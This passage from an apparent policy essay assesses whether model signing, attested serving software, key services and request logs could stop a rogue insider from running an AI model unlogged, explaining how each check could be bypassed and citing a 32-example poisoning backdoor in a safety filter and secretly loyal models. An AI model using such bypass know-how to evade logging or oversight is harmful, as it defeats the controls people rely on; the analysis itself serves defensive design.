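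Publishers have started to sign models, but users still decide whether to check the signatures. IBM describes model signing as experimental and tells users to install a program and run a command that names the expected IBM identity. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) lets each consumer choose which policies to enforce, because that makes it easier to react when an attacker compromises a supplier. Google (2025) pointed out that full protection would require a check at every step, including upload and deployment. No widely used program seems to refuse unsigned models by default. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that hardly any models on Hugging Face were signed in 2023, so a program that refused unsigned models would have blocked nearly all of them at the time.

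Model signing wouldn't stop Paul even if every program enforced it, because he wants the genuine model, which has a valid signature. Stopping him would require a check that somebody authorised this particular run or that the run will leave a record.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) comes closer to this. It aims to catch people who smuggle weights out of a data centre by hiding them in a model's answers. It proposes two ledgers, one for versions of the model and one for prompts and answers, both built as Merkle trees like the logs of Certificate Transparency. Whenever a server loads a model, a prompt or an answer, it computes its hash and looks it up in the matching ledger. Other machines keep the hashes they have seen and periodically check that none has been deleted from the ledgers. However, the scheme assumes that the company logs every message correctly,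 and Paul's server doesn't take part in the scheme.

### Signed software and signed requests

A check on the serving software suits the problem better, because the company can limit its approval to programs that record every request. Clusters that admit only signed images already check software this way, and would reject Paul's free serving program if he submitted it in the normal way. But he administers the servers, so he can bypass the check by starting the program directly on one of them.

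At the third point, AI services already reject prompts sent without a valid key. But the contractors had a valid key, and Paul's own serving program doesn't have to require one.

Signed requests from web agents serve a different purpose, which is to let a website recognise the agent. An agent here is a program in which a model visits websites and acts on them for a user. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how this could work. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a standard address, and the agent signs each request and includes a header with the key's location. The document is an IETF draft from September 2026 and not yet a standard.

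Several companies have adopted the method early. *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal website, lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Amazon among those that verify the signatures, and reports that Amazon's web firewall allows verified agents by default, with some restrictions. *Web Bot Auth*, by Fingerprint, a company that sells bot detection, explains that a correct signature lets a website identify the agent as a signed bot rather than as unknown automated traffic. A website can block unknown bots, but it can hardly refuse every unsigned request, because people's browsers don't sign theirs. An agent that passes for a person therefore needs no signature. Paul can also do without an agent by reading the model's instructions and typing the commands himself.

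### Labels on outputs

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, defines content credentials, which are signed records attached to a picture, video or other file. They can list the program that made the file and any later edits, and platforms that read them can show users a label. A screenshot doesn't carry the credentials over, and many legitimate files never had any, so a platform that refused files without them would reject much of what its users upload.

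Signatures are even harder to require for text, because a user can retype an answer on another computer or photograph the screen, and the copy won't carry the signature. A reader who insisted on proof of logged inference would have to refuse almost everything that people write themselves. If the reader made an exception for human writing, the user could claim to be the author.

Paul also doesn't need anyone to accept the text. A forged email achieves nothing until a mail server delivers it, nor does a malicious driver until Windows loads it, but the model's answer is useful to Paul as soon as he reads it. A check on outputs therefore comes too late, and at the three earlier points he has administrator rights over the server, which a mail forger lacks.

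### Nine clusters out of ten

Partial coverage also helps much less against Paul than against a mail forger. If receivers that hold 90% of all mailboxes refuse forgeries, they stop 900,000 of a million forged messages spread evenly across all mailboxes.

Suppose Paul's company keeps the model on ten clusters, and nine of them have a check that he can't switch off. He can still get every answer he wants by using the tenth.

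The company therefore needs every cluster to be secure at the same time. If each one has a chance p of having no gap, and the gaps are independent of one another, then

chance of no gap in n clusters = pⁿ

| Chance that one cluster has no gap | Ten clusters | Three clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 73% |
| 99% | 90% | 97% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.7% |

In practice, gaps are probably not independent. A team that sets up all the clusters the same way may repeat a mistake on every one or make none. But the table shows why a figure like 90%, which would be excellent for email, is poor here, and why having fewer clusters helps.

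### Scarce hardware

Paul has far fewer places to choose from than a mail forger, because large models need expensive chips in data centres that other people build, power and maintain. A company could keep its most dangerous models on three clusters instead of ten and concentrate its effort on those three. It might then achieve complete coverage, which was never possible across thousands of independent mail servers.

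How much this helps depends on what the insider wants to do. AI companies rarely publish the size of their newest models, so this example assumes a model with a trillion weights of one byte each, or about 1,000 gigabytes. It would fit on a server with eight chips of 192 gigabytes each, which has 1,536 gigabytes of memory. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, Paul needs one server out of 1,250, or 0.08% of the capacity. His colleagues could easily assume the missing server had a fault.

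Someone using AI to do the work of thousands of officials would need many servers for months. Customers would notice slower service, or colleagues would ask where the capacity had gone. Scarce hardware therefore protects much better against the coups Davidson and colleagues describe, in which AI replaces a large staff, than against someone using AI for one night to get hacking advice.

Monitoring could make small uses easier to find. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a detector that compares the electric current drawn by an AI chip with recordings of work the operator has declared. The detector gave false alarms for 0.6% of declared text generation. The test used one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, about 6,000 times smaller than the invented one above. The operator also controlled the chip during the reference recordings, so a dishonest operator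 could have included forbidden work in them. An alarm shows only that work was undeclared, and there may be an innocent reason for that. The current might reveal Paul's use if his server is supposed to be idle, but if it's supposed to be answering customers with the same model, his questions would probably look like theirs.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures all traffic entering and leaving a data centre and stores hashes of it. A separate cluster could later rerun the recorded requests and check whether the answers match. That could expose an insider who sends answers out over the network under a false log entry. But the proposal focuses on traffic to outside customers and leaves open how to find secret communication devices inside the building, so it would miss Paul's memory stick. Both methods can detect unlogged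 use afterwards but do not refuse it.

### Making other people necessary

The other half of the reply, that running a large model takes several people's cooperation, is true of building and maintaining the cluster, but Paul acts alone that night. A company would have to arrange its systems to prevent him from acting alone.

One option is to split the model so that it runs only if several parties each do part of the calculation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses this arrangement, which lets each party know when inference is taking place. The idea comes from treaties between countries, but two departments of a company could use it too. A party that sees only intermediate results can't read the prompts or answers, so the other party would have to send those as well. The first party could then re-run a small sample to check that they are genuine.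 The extra traffic would probably slow the model.

The company could instead withhold the key to the weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes proposed hardware that could prove that a model's weights have only ever gone to a named set of devices, because the sender encrypts them so that no other device can read them. Combined with remote attestation and a log, this could work as follows:

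1. The company stores the weights only in encrypted form. A separate team, or an outside organisation, runs the service that holds the key.
2. A server starts its software and sends the key service an attestation of which software it is running.
3. The key service compares this with a short list of approved builds, all of which log every request. If it finds a match, it records the event and encrypts the key for that server alone.
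4. For each request, the server sends a hash of the prompt and answer to a log that Paul doesn't control. It releases the answer only when it has a receipt.

If Paul starts his own serving program, the attestation doesn't match and he doesn't get the key to decrypt the weights. Deleting the check from his server doesn't help, because the weights are still unreadable. The Apple engineer has the same problem, since an unlisted server never receives a readable request. The log can hold only hashes while the company keeps the full text, so an outside log keeper needn't see customers' conversations.

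No AI company appears to have announced a system like this for all of its own staff's work. Such a system would leave gaps. Training produces readable weights before anyone encrypts them, and researchers who modify a model need to work with it. Paul has physical access to the machines, and the published attacks on attestation hardware are most practical for people with that access. Someone also has to approve the builds.

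A chief executive could order the team to approve a build without logging. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, which concerns models secretly trained to serve one person's interests, recommends that companies apply strict access rules to the training process, including for executives. The same reasoning applies to the key. An outside key holder can refuse an executive's order more easily than an employee can, although the company could end the contract and leave its next model out of the arrangement.

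### A verdict on each condition

1. Refusal costs honest producers a large part of their audience. **Possible**, if every cluster that holds the model demands approved software. The honest producers here are employees with ordinary work to do, and they would have nowhere else to run it. A company can impose this without waiting for its competitors.

2. The check covers every route. **Doubtful.** The company would have to protect the weights from the end of training onwards, on research machines as well as those that serve customers. If a readable copy gets out, anyone who can rent a large enough server can run the model. Outside inspectors could look for hidden clusters with the help of satellite images and suppliers' records, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concedes that these methods would struggle with a well-hidden site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements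 About AI Development* considers putting nearly all the world's AI chips under controls that let them run only approved models. That would close this route, but it would require the cooperation of chip makers and governments.

3. The opponent can't switch off the check. **Possible** against Paul, if other people hold the key and approve the builds. **Doubtful** against the company's leaders, even with an outside key holder, because they decide whether the arrangement continues.

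4. The proof establishes something a computer can verify, and the relying party knows which origins to trust. **Met now** for the narrow claim that a server is running a particular build, apart from attacks on the hardware. Private Cloud Compute checks this already, and an AI company knows its own builds. Whether a logged request is harmful is a matter of judgment, and an AI monitor that makes the judgment may itself be compromised. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to put a hidden weakness into a safety filter.

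5. Exemptions close without anyone having to act. **Possible**, if approval for each build expires after a few weeks and the key service sets the date. Researchers will probably ask for a build without logging so that they can look for faults, much as driver developers needed test signing. Readable copies of old weights never expire, but they matter less as newer models overtake them.

6. Wrong refusals are rare or cheap. **Possible**, with several copies of the log and the key service and a period in audit mode first. If the log fails and the servers fail closed, every customer loses the service. If they fail open, Paul can cause the fault on purpose. The company could limit the damage by failing closed only for unreleased models and staff use, where an outage costs it less.

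7. Revocation reaches the check before the damage. **Doubtful.** Withdrawing approval stops the next run but can't take back an answer that somebody has read. Paul needed four hours. In the contractors' case, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then the access had been open for several weeks.
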